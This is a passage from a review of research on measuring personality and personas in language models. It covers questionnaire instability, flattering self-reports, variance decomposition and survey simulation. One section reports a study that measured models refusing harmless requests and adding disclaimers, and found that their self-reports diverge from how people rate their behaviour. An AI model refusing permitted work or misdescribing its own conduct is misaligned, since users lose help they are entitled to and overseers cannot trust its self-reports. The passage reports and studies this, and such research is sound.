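*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*),

where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, two equally neurotic respondents should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. When people take the 60-item BFI-2, the items fall into five clear blocks, one for each trait. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of several settings, most of them with personas, and found no such blocks. They conclude that the models either lack a human kind of personality or have one that the test doesn't measure. The personas may be part of the reason, since short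 biographies with remarks like "I love to hike" might not differ enough in neuroticism for a neuroticism block to appear.

Models also tend to give flattering answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many of 100 Big Five items each prompt contained. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 with one item per prompt to 2.02 with twenty, a drop of about 1.1 standard deviations in the human population. Its scores on the other four traits, for which a high score is flattering, rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points.

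Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that someone is testing their personality. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only one item. This is better evidence than the identification rates because GPT-4 was told about the test without being shown more items. A habit of agreeing can't explain the whole effect, since wording every item in reverse cut the average shift only by roughly half.

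Paraphrasing the items and shuffling their order made little difference to this bias, and the answers were internally consistent, with α above 0.8 on each scale. So a score can pass the usual reliability checks and still be almost a point too low. In a persona experiment, this bias could make the model look calmer without a persona than it would if the items were asked one at a time, which would exaggerate the effect of a neurotic persona. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports a similar gap between direct questionnaires, where models suppress undesirable traits, and indirect ones, where those traits appear.

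### Reordering and rewording on a larger scale

The early objections rested on a few models from 2023, so it was unclear whether larger ones would be steadier. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the largest test of this. The abstract gives the number of open models as 25, but the paper's list has 29 models, including two versions of Claude, and ranges from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models gave over two million responses to the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

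In Tosato and colleagues' main experiment, each model answered the items one at a time in a single conversation, in 250 random orders. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so any variation should have come from the order, which changes the questions and answers before each item. They calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item and averaged it over the items. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had average standard deviations greater than 0.3 on the five-point scale.

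A model that answers 2 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has an SD of exactly 0.3. That is the variation in a single item, and a trait score averages several. If *k* items each have an SD of *s*, and their fluctuations correlate at *r*, the SD of the trait score is

*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*).

For eight neuroticism items with *s* = 0.3, the trait score has an SD of 0.11 if the items fluctuate independently and 0.30 if they all move together. Both are small compared with the 3.33-point shift that Serapio-García and colleagues produced in GPT-4o with their adjectives. But if two models' default scores differ by 0.2, a different item order could easily reverse their ranking. So this instability is a much bigger problem for claims about default profiles than for claims that a strong persona works.

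To test the effect of rewording, Tosato and colleagues had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item, which two of the researchers checked. Paraphrasing increased variability beyond what reordering alone produced in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in 19 smaller models. They also gave the paraphrased items with and without the earlier questions and answers from the conversation. Including these made the smaller models much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent, perhaps because larger models are better at matching what they have already said.

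Reasoning before answering also tended to increase variability, although it usually made the models more confident in each answer. Tosato and colleagues measured confidence by perplexity, which for a single answer is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Once a model has written an argument for a rating of 2, a 2 is nearly certain, but in another run it may argue for a 4. These comparisons used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at zero. At that temperature, random sampling has many chances to make two long chains of reasoning diverge, so the extra variability may come partly from sampling rather than from sensitivity to question order.

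In the extended version of the paper, the Buddhist monk and teacher personas gave less variable answers than the ordinary assistant, while a persona with schizophrenia gave more variable ones. An antisocial persona changed the trait scores sharply but not the variability, which weakens the abstract's general claim that misaligned personas are more variable.

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether scores were unstable because the questionnaires were written for humans. They changed "Worries a lot" to "Focuses on potential problems", for example, and "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Scores on the adapted items were about as unstable as on the originals, so unsuitable wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But nobody has validated the new items, and a model might focus on potential problems because it reviews code carefully, which is different from worrying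 a lot.

### Steadier scores and hidden patterns

More training might make a model's answers more stable. Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned five models, the largest of them GPT-3.5, on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had taken a Big Five test. Each essay had a high or low label for each of the five traits, so there were 32 possible profiles. Fine-tuning reduced the spread of questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%. However, Rajput and colleagues calculated the spread over all 32 profiles, so it could also have shrunk because the answers depended less on the assigned profile.

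The fine-tuned models were not noticeably better at matching the profiles. No model got all five traits right for more than 3 of the 32 profiles, compared with 1 expected by chance, and Gemma 7B matched 3 before any fine-tuning. Rajput and colleagues argue that researchers who report success one trait at a time overstate it, because guessing gets each trait right half the time.

The full-profile test is very strict, though. If a model gets each trait right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole profile right with probability *q*⁵. At 62% per trait, that is about 9%, or 3 profiles in 32. A model could do moderately well on neuroticism and still fail this test almost every time. For an experiment that manipulates only neuroticism, the full profile is mainly useful for detecting unwanted changes in the other traits.

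Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, asked whether a persona also shows in the correlations among a model's answers, which trait totals discard. GPT-4o answered a 50-item questionnaire as American and Chinese-American characters. Randomising the question order reduced performance based on Big Five totals by 21% and performance based on the correlations by 42%. When the characters got the questions in the same order, performance based on the correlations recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the totals.

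Yuan concludes that the pattern depends on the order of the questions and isn't an inherent property of the persona. Order effects can therefore carry information about the persona that the totals miss. Yuan's conclusion also gives researchers a reason to be careful with factor analysis and Cronbach's α, which both rely on correlations among answers. However, question order can't explain all of what Sühr and colleagues found, because the five blocks were still missing in one setting where the models saw each item in a separate conversation.

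### Comparing self-reports with observer ratings

Observer ratings avoid some of these problems because they score text that the model wrote for another purpose. Self-reports and observer ratings can disagree even about an assigned persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in long conversations. From turn 6 to turn 18, the average self-report for the high-symptom personas changed by only 0.20, while observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the form of the prompt.

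The models may still have remembered the persona. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) points out that a questionnaire covers every symptom directly, while an observer can score only the symptoms that appear in a stretch of conversation. A character who worries a lot may have no occasion to show it while discussing a recipe. The self-report measures whether the model can still describe its character when asked, and the observer rating measures whether it shows that character unprompted.

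*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares the self-reports and behavior of models without personas. Contreras wrote 300 items about model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The answers formed five factors, none of them a Big Five trait, with α of at least 0.93. The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

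Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only .09 on average. For guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse doubtful requests, the correlation was −.14, although people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average on guardedness, while people rated it well above average. Verbosity was the partial exception, at .40. Contreras estimates that, because people's ratings were imperfect, the highest possible correlations were between .55 and .78, but most were far below that.

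Many studies use another language model as the observer, because it is cheap and can rate thousands of texts. Such judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own outputs. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Contreras used three judges from different companies and didn't let any of them rate models from its own company. This prevents direct favouritism within a company, but the judges can still share a bias with the models they rate.

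Suppose post-training has taught a model to give eager, neatly organised answers and to describe itself as highly responsive. If the judge's post-training favoured the same style, the judge will rate those answers as highly responsive, whether or not people do. The model's self-report and the judge's rating then agree because both models learned the same standard. Adding judges that also learned that standard doesn't help, and neither does checking that the judges agree with one another.

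Contreras found some evidence of this for responsiveness. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, though the judges' and people's ratings correlated at .59. If a single shared quality explained all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should have been at least .53 × .59, or about .31. With only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

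Persona experiments could have a similar problem. A model told to be neurotic may fill its replies with apologies and second thoughts, and a judge model trained on much the same text may rate them as highly neurotic because both models learned the same stereotype of how a neurotic character sounds. People should therefore rate at least a sample of the texts, without knowing which persona produced them.

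### Whether instability counts against the trait or the instrument

Tosato and colleagues suggest that the instability arises because the models themselves may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found unstable scores on retesting and concluded that a model's traits are not fixed. A trait should persist when circumstances change, and moving an item from tenth place to thirtieth barely changes them. An anxious person who ticks the wrong box is still anxious outside the test. But a model has no life apart from its responses to text, so if trivial changes to the text alter its answers, there may be no underlying tendency for the questionnaire to measure.

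Other researchers blame the questionnaire. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), repeated measurements under neutral conditions varied very little, and neuroticism was low to moderate in every system. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, also describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and Alpaca 7B were nearly as stable as people. Agreeing with everything and favouring certain answer options are habits of filling in forms, and a model with these habits could still write consistently calm replies. The choice of questionnaire also matters. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that questions about a specific behaviour predicted that behaviour at about .40 within the same session, while Big Five scores did not predict it. Asking the questions may have produced part of that agreement, since models tended to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it.

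The human ratings of guardedness suggest that the questionnaire is at fault. People and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, with a correlation of .63, so there were real differences in behaviour that the self-reports missed. A model's other responses can be consistent even where its questionnaire answers are not. But guardedness isn't neuroticism, and 20 requests are a narrow sample of behaviour.

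Averaging over many item orders removes most random variation in the scores, but not a shift that always goes the same way, like GPT-4's drop in neuroticism when it saw twenty items at once. A researcher who wants to report a default profile should therefore vary the format as well as repeat the test.

A direct comparison would measure neuroticism in many models with several questionnaire formats and, separately, in rated conversations on several topics. If the models ranked in the same order across conversation topics but not across questionnaire formats, the questionnaires would be at fault. If the order changed across both, the case against a stable trait would be much stronger. Contreras made part of the questionnaire comparison, for other traits, and found that direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the 25 models in unrelated ways, with an average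 correlation of −.07.

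## Working out how much of the variation the persona explains

Once a persona works and the score is trustworthy, a researcher can compare the persona's effect with everything else that changes the score. The usual method is to run several personas on several models, repeat each combination many times, and calculate each cause's share of the total variance in scores. Three teams published these shares for persona prompts in 2026. Two found measures on which the persona accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The third found that the persona often accounted for less than changes in wording and format that should make no difference.

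### Dividing up the spread

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Suppose models average 1.5 on a five-point neuroticism scale under one persona and 4.5 under another. The mean is 3 and each persona's average is 1.5 points from it, so the variance due to the persona is 1.5², or 2.25. Suppose also that some models score slightly higher than others whatever the persona, with a variance of 0.09, and that repeated runs of one prompt on one model have a variance of 0.16. If these causes act independently, the total variance is 2.5, and the persona explains 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%, of it.

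Now replace the two personas with milder ones that score 2.8 and 3.2, and change nothing else.

| Persona scores | Persona variance | Model variance | Noise | Persona share | Model share | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 14% | 31% | 55% |

The models differ by the same amount in both experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Their share of the variance rises from 4% to 31% only because the personas differ less in the second experiment. A share of variance always depends on which personas and models the experimenter chose to compare. A reader might therefore conclude from the first result alone that the choice of model hardly matters, or from the second alone that the persona hardly does.

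Real models also respond to the same persona by different amounts, so a fuller equation for the score of persona *p* on model *m* in run *r* is

*Y*ₚₘᵣ = μ + αₚ + βₘ + (αβ)ₚₘ + εₚₘᵣ.

Here μ is the overall mean, αₚ is the effect of the persona, and βₘ is the effect of the model. The interaction (αβ)ₚₘ is whatever a particular pairing of persona and model adds beyond those two effects, and ε is the noise between runs. Each term except μ has a variance, called its variance component, and its share of the total variation is that component divided by the sum of all four. Separating the interaction from the noise requires several runs of every pairing, because with only one run, an unusual result could come from either.

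*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied this equation to a test of creativity. Twelve models listed uses for a plastic bottle under ten different prompts, 100 times each. For the originality of the ideas, the model explained 41% of the variance, the prompt 36%, their interaction 12% and noise 11%. For the number of ideas in the same answers, the model explained 51% and the prompt only 4%. The prompts encouraged original ideas but mostly did not address how many to list, so how much the prompt matters depends on which outcome is measured.

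Researchers who choose the levels of each factor themselves often report η² (eta squared) instead of variance components. It is the sum of squared deviations that goes with one factor, divided by the total:

η² = *SS*(effect) / *SS*(total).

Noise alone makes the averages of two groups differ a little, so η² is slightly too high. The statistic ω² (omega squared) subtracts the amount that noise would be expected to contribute:

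ω² = (*SS*(effect) − *df*(effect) × *MS*(error)) / (*SS*(total) + *MS*(error)).

*MS*(error) is the noise variance. For a single factor, the degrees of freedom, *df*, is the number of levels minus one. A third version, partial η², is *SS*(effect) / (*SS*(effect) + *SS*(error)). It leaves the other factors out of the denominator, so it compares the persona only with noise.

The persona's share of the variance also depends on whether the analysis treats the personas as the only ones of interest or as a sample from a larger population. If they are a sample, the software divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of personas. With two personas at 1.5 and 4.5, this doubles the persona variance to 4.5 and raises its share to 95%.

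### Trait, role and style in the same dialogues

The 93% figure for neuroticism in Nagao and colleagues' dialogues is an ω² from one part of a larger experiment. They crossed six trait conditions (high on one of the Big Five, or no trait) with three roles and three speaking styles (emotional, rational or unspecified). GPT-5.2 produced 20 dialogues in English for each of the 54 combinations, 1,080 in total, and another 1,080 in Japanese. The neuroticism prompt was "You are anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying."

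Their published *F* statistics are enough to rebuild the figure. *F* is an effect's mean square divided by the noise variance, so multiplying *F* by the degrees of freedom gives the effect's sum of squares in units of noise. For neuroticism with role varied, that is 3,258.5 for the trait prompt, 110.6 for the role, 33.3 for their interaction and 114 for noise, a total of about 3,516. Then

ω² = (3,258.5 − 1) / (3,516.4 + 1) = 0.926.

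The same arithmetic gives 0.053 for agreeableness. In other words, the neuroticism prompt separated the two groups of dialogues by about ten times the typical spread between repeated dialogues, and the agreeableness prompt by about half that spread.

This table shows the ω² of the trait prompt in three analyses of the English dialogues. The first varies role with no style instruction, the second varies style in free chat, and the third varies both.

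| Trait | Role varied | Style varied | Both varied | Largest other factor when both varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.31 | Role, 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Style, 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 | Style, 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Style, 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.68 | Role, 0.08 |

How much of the variance a trait prompt explains depends on what else varies, most clearly for openness. The openness prompt explained 73% of the variance when speaking style was the only other factor that varied, but 25% when role varied, because a shop conversation about electronics leaves little room for imagination regardless of the prompt. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, telling the model to speak rationally or emotionally changed the ratings far more than naming the trait did.

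The share of variance explained by the neuroticism prompt fell from 0.93 to 0.68 once both role and style varied, mostly because role and style added to the total variance. Partial η², which ignores the variance due to role and style, was 0.97 in the first analysis and still 0.91 in the last, so the prompt's effect remained very strong compared with noise.

A ceiling also affected the neuroticism results. In free chat, dialogues with the neuroticism prompt received the maximum rating in all three styles. Nagao and colleagues point out that, as a result, the effect of style and the interaction between trait and style have the same *F*, 35.34. If style shifts the ratings only when the prompt names no trait, the average shift across the two prompts is half the shift seen without a trait. Each prompt's shift then differs from the average by that same half, so the main effect and the interaction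 are equal. We can't tell from these data whether an emotional or a rational style would have changed a moderately neurotic character. The ceiling also removes noise, since dialogues that all score 5 cannot vary, and with less noise the prompt explains a larger share of the variation.

Each analysis compared "high" only with "unspecified". No prompt specified low neuroticism or low agreeableness, so the table shows how far GPT-5.2 moves up from its default on each trait, which may differ from its full range.

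Ratings from a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated with Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 0.90 on neuroticism but only 0.50 on agreeableness. Part of that gap would arise even between equally careful judges, because their ratings correlate poorly when the dialogues barely differ. Language sometimes mattered too. An emotional style with no trait prompt raised neuroticism ratings substantially in English chat but less in Japanese.

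### Seven models and an ADHD persona

Measuring how much models differ requires testing more than one. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues tested seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The personas described adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and a default condition had no persona. They wrote each persona in three formats: a plain description, scores out of 7 and a paraphrase of the description. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three other model instances, which did not see the persona, rated the workday description on a matching form. Fifty runs of each combination gave 3,473 conversations.

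| Source of variance | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt format | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

These are the strongest published figures for the view that the persona determines the output and the model adds almost nothing. The observer ratings also have some human support, since five psychologists who rated 20 of the descriptions without knowing the persona gave averages close to the model judges'.

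But the average self-reports for the personas were very far apart: 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The range from low to high covered more than three quarters of the scale, so differences between models would have had to be large to explain much of the variation.

The experiment that produced the 0.3% figure also tested the same models without a persona. Their default self-reports averaged 14.7, ranging from 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 17.9 for Claude. From the published means and standard deviations, we estimate that model choice explains about 54% of the variance in this condition, or 44% without DeepSeek, which was also the least consistent model. For observer ratings, the figure is about 63%.

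The 0.3% is also small because the equation that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted has one constant for each model and no interaction between model and persona. It therefore captures only differences between models that point the same way under every persona. Claude had the highest self-report of the seven with no persona and the lowest, 15.7, with the moderate persona. Differences like these largely cancel in a single constant, and whatever the constant misses goes into the residual. The differences between models within each persona add up to about 2.5% of the total variation, roughly eight times the reported share. That is still small next to the persona's share, but it means that the models differed mainly in how they responded to each persona. This gives little support to the idea that a model's default carries over from one persona to another.

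Prompt format also explains only 0.5% of the variance overall, but including the extreme personas masks its effect within the moderate persona, where it explains about 40%. Average self-reports for the moderate persona were 15.1 with the numerical format, 19.3 with the paraphrase and 21.1 with the plain description. Some of this gap is probably due to a real difference in meaning, since the numerical version describes "mild" symptoms that cause only minor disruption, while the plain description mentions forgotten appointments and missed deadlines. An experimenter who needs a moderate character has to be much more careful about wording than the overall 0.5% suggests.

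In the 18-turn conversations, observer ratings fell while self-reports held steady. Between turns 6 and 18, the average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate persona. GPT 5.1's high persona lost 5.5 points and Claude's lost 1.6. The turn accounts for only 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings, even though the high persona's observer-rated symptoms fell by a fifth. This share is small because the low and default conditions, which had little room to fall, rose slightly and reduced the average change, and because the large differences between personas again increased the total variance. The persona accounted for 80% of the variance in observer ratings, down from 90% in the single descriptions.

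### Everyday personas against the format of the test

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a questionnaire score is a prompt artefact. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Each model answered as five different people, with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the item and the answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. The versions were meant to be equivalent. The researchers reworded the personas themselves and took most of the other versions from published research. Combining all of these gave 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for every item.

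For each prompt they took the probability that the model gave to each of the five answers, instead of a single answer. They then needed a way to say how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and chose the 1-Wasserstein distance. If *F*(*k*) is the probability of answering *k* or lower under one prompt and *G*(*k*) is the same for another, the distance is

*d* = |*F*(1) − *G*(1)| + |*F*(2) − *G*(2)| + |*F*(3) − *G*(3)| + |*F*(4) − *G*(4)|.

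A model that always answers 2 under one prompt and 3 under the other has a distance of 1. If it always answers 5 under the second prompt instead, the distance is 3.

A sum of squares normally needs a mean, but it can also come from the distances between pairs. For *N* prompts, with *dᵢⱼ* as the distance between prompts *i* and *j*,

*SS*(total) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *dᵢⱼ*² over all pairs.

To find the share of one component, such as the persona, Schwager and colleagues made the same calculation within each group of prompts that used the same persona and added up the results to get *SS*(within). The distance-based *R*² is then

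*R*² = (*SS*(total) − *SS*(within)) / *SS*(total).

When the distance is the ordinary difference between two numbers, this is identical to η².

Equivalent prompts for the same persona and Big Five item gave answers that differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 scale points, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option symbols generally moved the answers more than rewording the item or the persona. The persona explained close to none of the variation in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters the four artefact components together explained more than the persona did on some items. On the second questionnaire, artefacts accounted for 80% to 100% of the explained variation on the median item for most models.

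The comparison can make the persona's contribution look small because it sets one component against the sum of four. If all five explained equal amounts of the variation, the artefact share would be 80%. A share just above 50% means that the persona explained nearly as much as the other four combined.

The persona descriptions included little about personality. One describes a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and coding late at night with too much coffee. A reader could hardly tell from this how much she worries. If the five personas are about equally neurotic, a perfect model would give similar answers for each on the neuroticism items, and the persona's share of the variation would be small because the model was accurate. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that weak trait content may have made the artefacts look more dominant. But weak trait content cannot explain the differences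 of 0.5 to 1.05 points, which come from comparisons within one persona.

The five versions of the instructions may also not be equivalent. Only one explicitly asks the model to answer in a way that matches its description. Another mentions a psychological evaluation, which could prompt the flattering answers that Salecha and colleagues found when they told GPT-4 it was taking a personality survey. Some of the variation treated here as an artefact may therefore be a sensible response to a different request.

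### Why the three results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from how far apart the personas are. The ADHD experiment resembles the example with personas at 1.5 and 4.5, and the everyday personas resemble the one at 2.8 and 3.2. In the GPT-5.2 dialogues, the neuroticism prompt pushed ratings to the top of the scale from a default that names no trait, so it belongs with the extreme personas. The agreeableness prompt in the same dialogues behaved like a mild persona.

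The word "prompt" also refers to different things in the two studies. In the ADHD experiment, the prompt factor is the format of the persona, and the questionnaire stayed the same. Schwager and colleagues also varied the persona's wording and found that it usually mattered less than the instructions and option symbols. So the two studies agree about the factor they both varied, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did not vary the factors that affected the small models most. The finding that prompt format explains 0.5% of the variation doesn't show what would happen if the answer options were labelled A to E. In the GPT-5.2 dialogues, the model filled in no questionnaire, so the way it responds to answer options could not affect the ratings.

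Single items are also noisier than total scores. If a change of format makes a model agree more with everything, the effect roughly cancels out in a total that includes reversed items, but an analysis of single items counts every shift in full. The ADHD experiment also used larger models, the smallest of which had 70 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest that Schwager's team tested. The persona's share of the variation grew with size among the team's smaller models, so it may well be larger in current leading ones, but no one has run the same design on them.

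To settle the matter, a study should give the same models both mild and extreme personas, and also vary the instructions and option symbols. It should report the size of each effect in scale points next to its share of the variation. A result such as "the personas differed by 3 points, the models by 0.3 and the formats by 0.5" stays true when someone else picks different personas, but "the persona explained 90%" does not. An experiment with agents could also vary the story around the task.

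### Whether neuroticism moves most because it starts low

In the GPT-5.2 dialogues, the persona explained a larger share of the variation in neuroticism than in any other trait. Models usually score low on neuroticism when the prompt names no persona, so a request for high neuroticism can raise the score across most of the scale. Agreeableness has less room to rise because developers have already trained the assistant to be kind and helpful. If these starting points explain the difference, a request for low neuroticism should change the score very little.

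We can test this reasoning on the ADHD data, though not for neuroticism itself, because the same models' default scores differ greatly between the two measures. The default score was 14.7 in self-reports, near the middle of the scale, and 2.2 in observer ratings, near the bottom. The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate how much of the variation the persona would have explained if the experiment had included only two conditions of equal size.

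| Conditions compared | Persona share, self-report | Persona share, observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Default and low | 80% | 20% |
| Default and moderate | 17% | 84% |
| Default and high | 79% | 94% |
| Low and high | 98% | 95% |

When the default score is near the middle of the scale, the low and high personas explain almost equal shares of the variation. When it is near the floor, the high persona explains 94% and the low persona 20%. Both columns use the same personas, models and trait, so a low starting point can produce the pattern for neuroticism. It leaves scores more room to rise, and it reduces the noise in the default condition because scores near zero cannot vary much. Similarly, the moderate persona's effect on self-reports looks small only because the models' default answers happened to be close to moderate.

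In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's default neuroticism was 3.12, slightly above the middle of the scale, so its results show whether neuroticism still moves most when it doesn't start low. Their generated portraits raised neuroticism by 0.63 points, less than openness, which started at 3.50 and rose by 1.04.

However, the room a score has to move on the scale cannot be the whole explanation. When Kao and Volkova asked Claude 3 Haiku for low agreeableness, it still scored 3.39, although most of the scale lay below its starting score. Post-training may make some traits hard to shift in certain directions, however much room there is. Neuroticism may also show up more strongly in ratings because worry is easy to notice in a conversation.

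A direct test would push every trait up and down from each model's default and compare how far it moves in each direction. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 models toward and away from each of the Big Five traits. This is the right design, but their aim was to compare steering methods.

### Variation in outputs and variation among people

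Many researchers want to use personas so that a model can stand in for survey respondents. But personas can explain a large share of the variance in a model's outputs even if those outputs don't differ in the way the people do. Suppose a model answers a survey as 1,000 real people, and someone then shuffles the results so that each person gets a stranger's set of answers. The persona still explains exactly as much of the variance, but the answers no longer tell us anything about the individuals.

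For simulation, the important measure is the share of variance in human answers that the model recovers. That share is limited by how well facts about people predict their answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, began by measuring this limit. They used regression to predict human judgments, such as how toxic a post is, from facts about the person judging, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits. In ten datasets, these facts explained about a tenth of the variance or less. For votes in the 2012 US presidential election, they explained 72%.

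Hu and Collier then gave the same facts to language models as personas. On questions from the election survey, the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with extra training, captured about 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. If the facts explain half of the variance in human answers, the model would therefore capture about 40% of the total. Where the facts explained less than a tenth, the model often captured none. These models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but no model can recover differences between people that the persona doesn't describe.

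A persona can also improve predictions without conveying anything about the person. On one toxicity dataset, adding personas raised the variance that the base version of Llama 2 70B explained from 17% to 40%, although facts about the annotators explained only about 3% in the regression. Hu and Collier describe the Llama 2 models as too sensitive to personas. Most of the gain must have come from something other than those facts. Perhaps the extra text helped a model without instruction tuning use the rating scale.

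Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, remove that kind of gain before they score a model. They subtract the average human answer to each item from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, and square the correlation between what remains. If *z* is the person's answer, *ẑ* the prediction and *z̄* the average human answer to the item, the score is

*R*² = corr(*z* − *z̄*, *ẑ* − *z̄*)².

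A model that gives everyone the average answer scores zero on this measure. Across four public datasets, the main predictions that earlier studies had released scored between 1.8% and 10.8%. On ordinary measures of accuracy, the average human answer scored higher than the model in all four datasets, for example 76.9 to 75.8 out of 100 in the one with the richest comparison of personas. High accuracy can therefore be reached without any persona information.

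People are not fully consistent, so no model could reach 100%. In one dataset, 2,058 participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 reflected people who answer higher or lower in general. The other 55 were specific to a person and an item, as when someone is relaxed about money but dreads speaking in public. The model recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while participants' own earlier answers recovered 58%.

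That split probably understates the general part for personality research. The items covered policies, economic choices and much else, whereas psychologists chose the items on a neuroticism scale because the answers rise and fall together. Still, a prompt that says only "very neurotic" describes the general part and leaves the rest to whatever the model associates with a typical neurotic person.

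Richer personas helped a little. In the dataset with 18 separate studies, GPT-4.1 scored 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with each participant's full survey record. Reassigning the predictions to other participants in the same study cut the 4.4% to at most 0.04%, so the model did use information about individuals. A regression on the same records reached 9.0%. The regression could also learn from other participants' answers to each item, but its result shows that the records contained more information than the model extracted.

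Fine-tuning on human answers made the predictions vary more, but the added variation had little to do with the real participants. In the same dataset, fine-tuning widened the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, which looks like a much more realistic population. The person-specific signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In Ahn and colleagues' second pair of models, this signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

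Differences between models can even carry information that personas don't. Test designers want to know how well each exam question separates strong students from weak ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested whether models could estimate this when given personas of different ability. The high-ability persona raised the log-odds of a correct answer by only 0.034 over the low-ability one, which would take a model from 80% correct to about 80.5%. Treating one model's four prompt conditions as four students gave estimates with an average correlation of −0.006 with the human results. Treating different models as the students, with one prompt condition drawn at random for each, gave a correlation of 0.21. The useful variation here came from the models, because a capable model told to be a poor student mostly kept giving the right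 answers.

One response is to replace the persona text with a set of continuous values, as *Beyond Persona Prompting* does. Training fits these values to people's scores on the underlying traits. The method succeeds if the simulated population reproduces the relations among traits, and between traits and other measures, that researchers find in people. A persona prompt can raise the average neuroticism score and still fail this test if every character it produces is neurotic in the same way.

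## Testing whether the persona changes what the model does

Most scores so far came from questionnaires or ratings of what a model wrote, as with the observer-rated ADHD symptoms. Behavioural tasks score the model's choices, such as how many cards it turns over in a gamble, whether it accepts an offer, or whether it abandons an answer when the user disagrees. People who use neurotic personas to simulate investors or patients rely on the persona to change choices like these.

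A shift in a model's questionnaire answers is weak evidence that a persona will change what the model does, because the model may only be matching the items to similar words in the prompt. Suppose a model given an anxious persona is offered a gamble whose description doesn't mention worry. For the persona to affect its choice, the model has to connect anxiety with a dislike of losses, and that connection has to outweigh everything else in the prompt that bears on the choice, such as the odds or an instruction to score as many points as possible.

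*ActTraitBench* compared self-reports with decisions in 14 models by measuring how far each was from the trait level the persona called for. In 12 of the models, decisions were further from that level than self-reports were. With no persona, nine of the 14 showed more openness in their decisions than in their self-reports, so models don't always overstate their traits.

### Choosing a task the trait should affect

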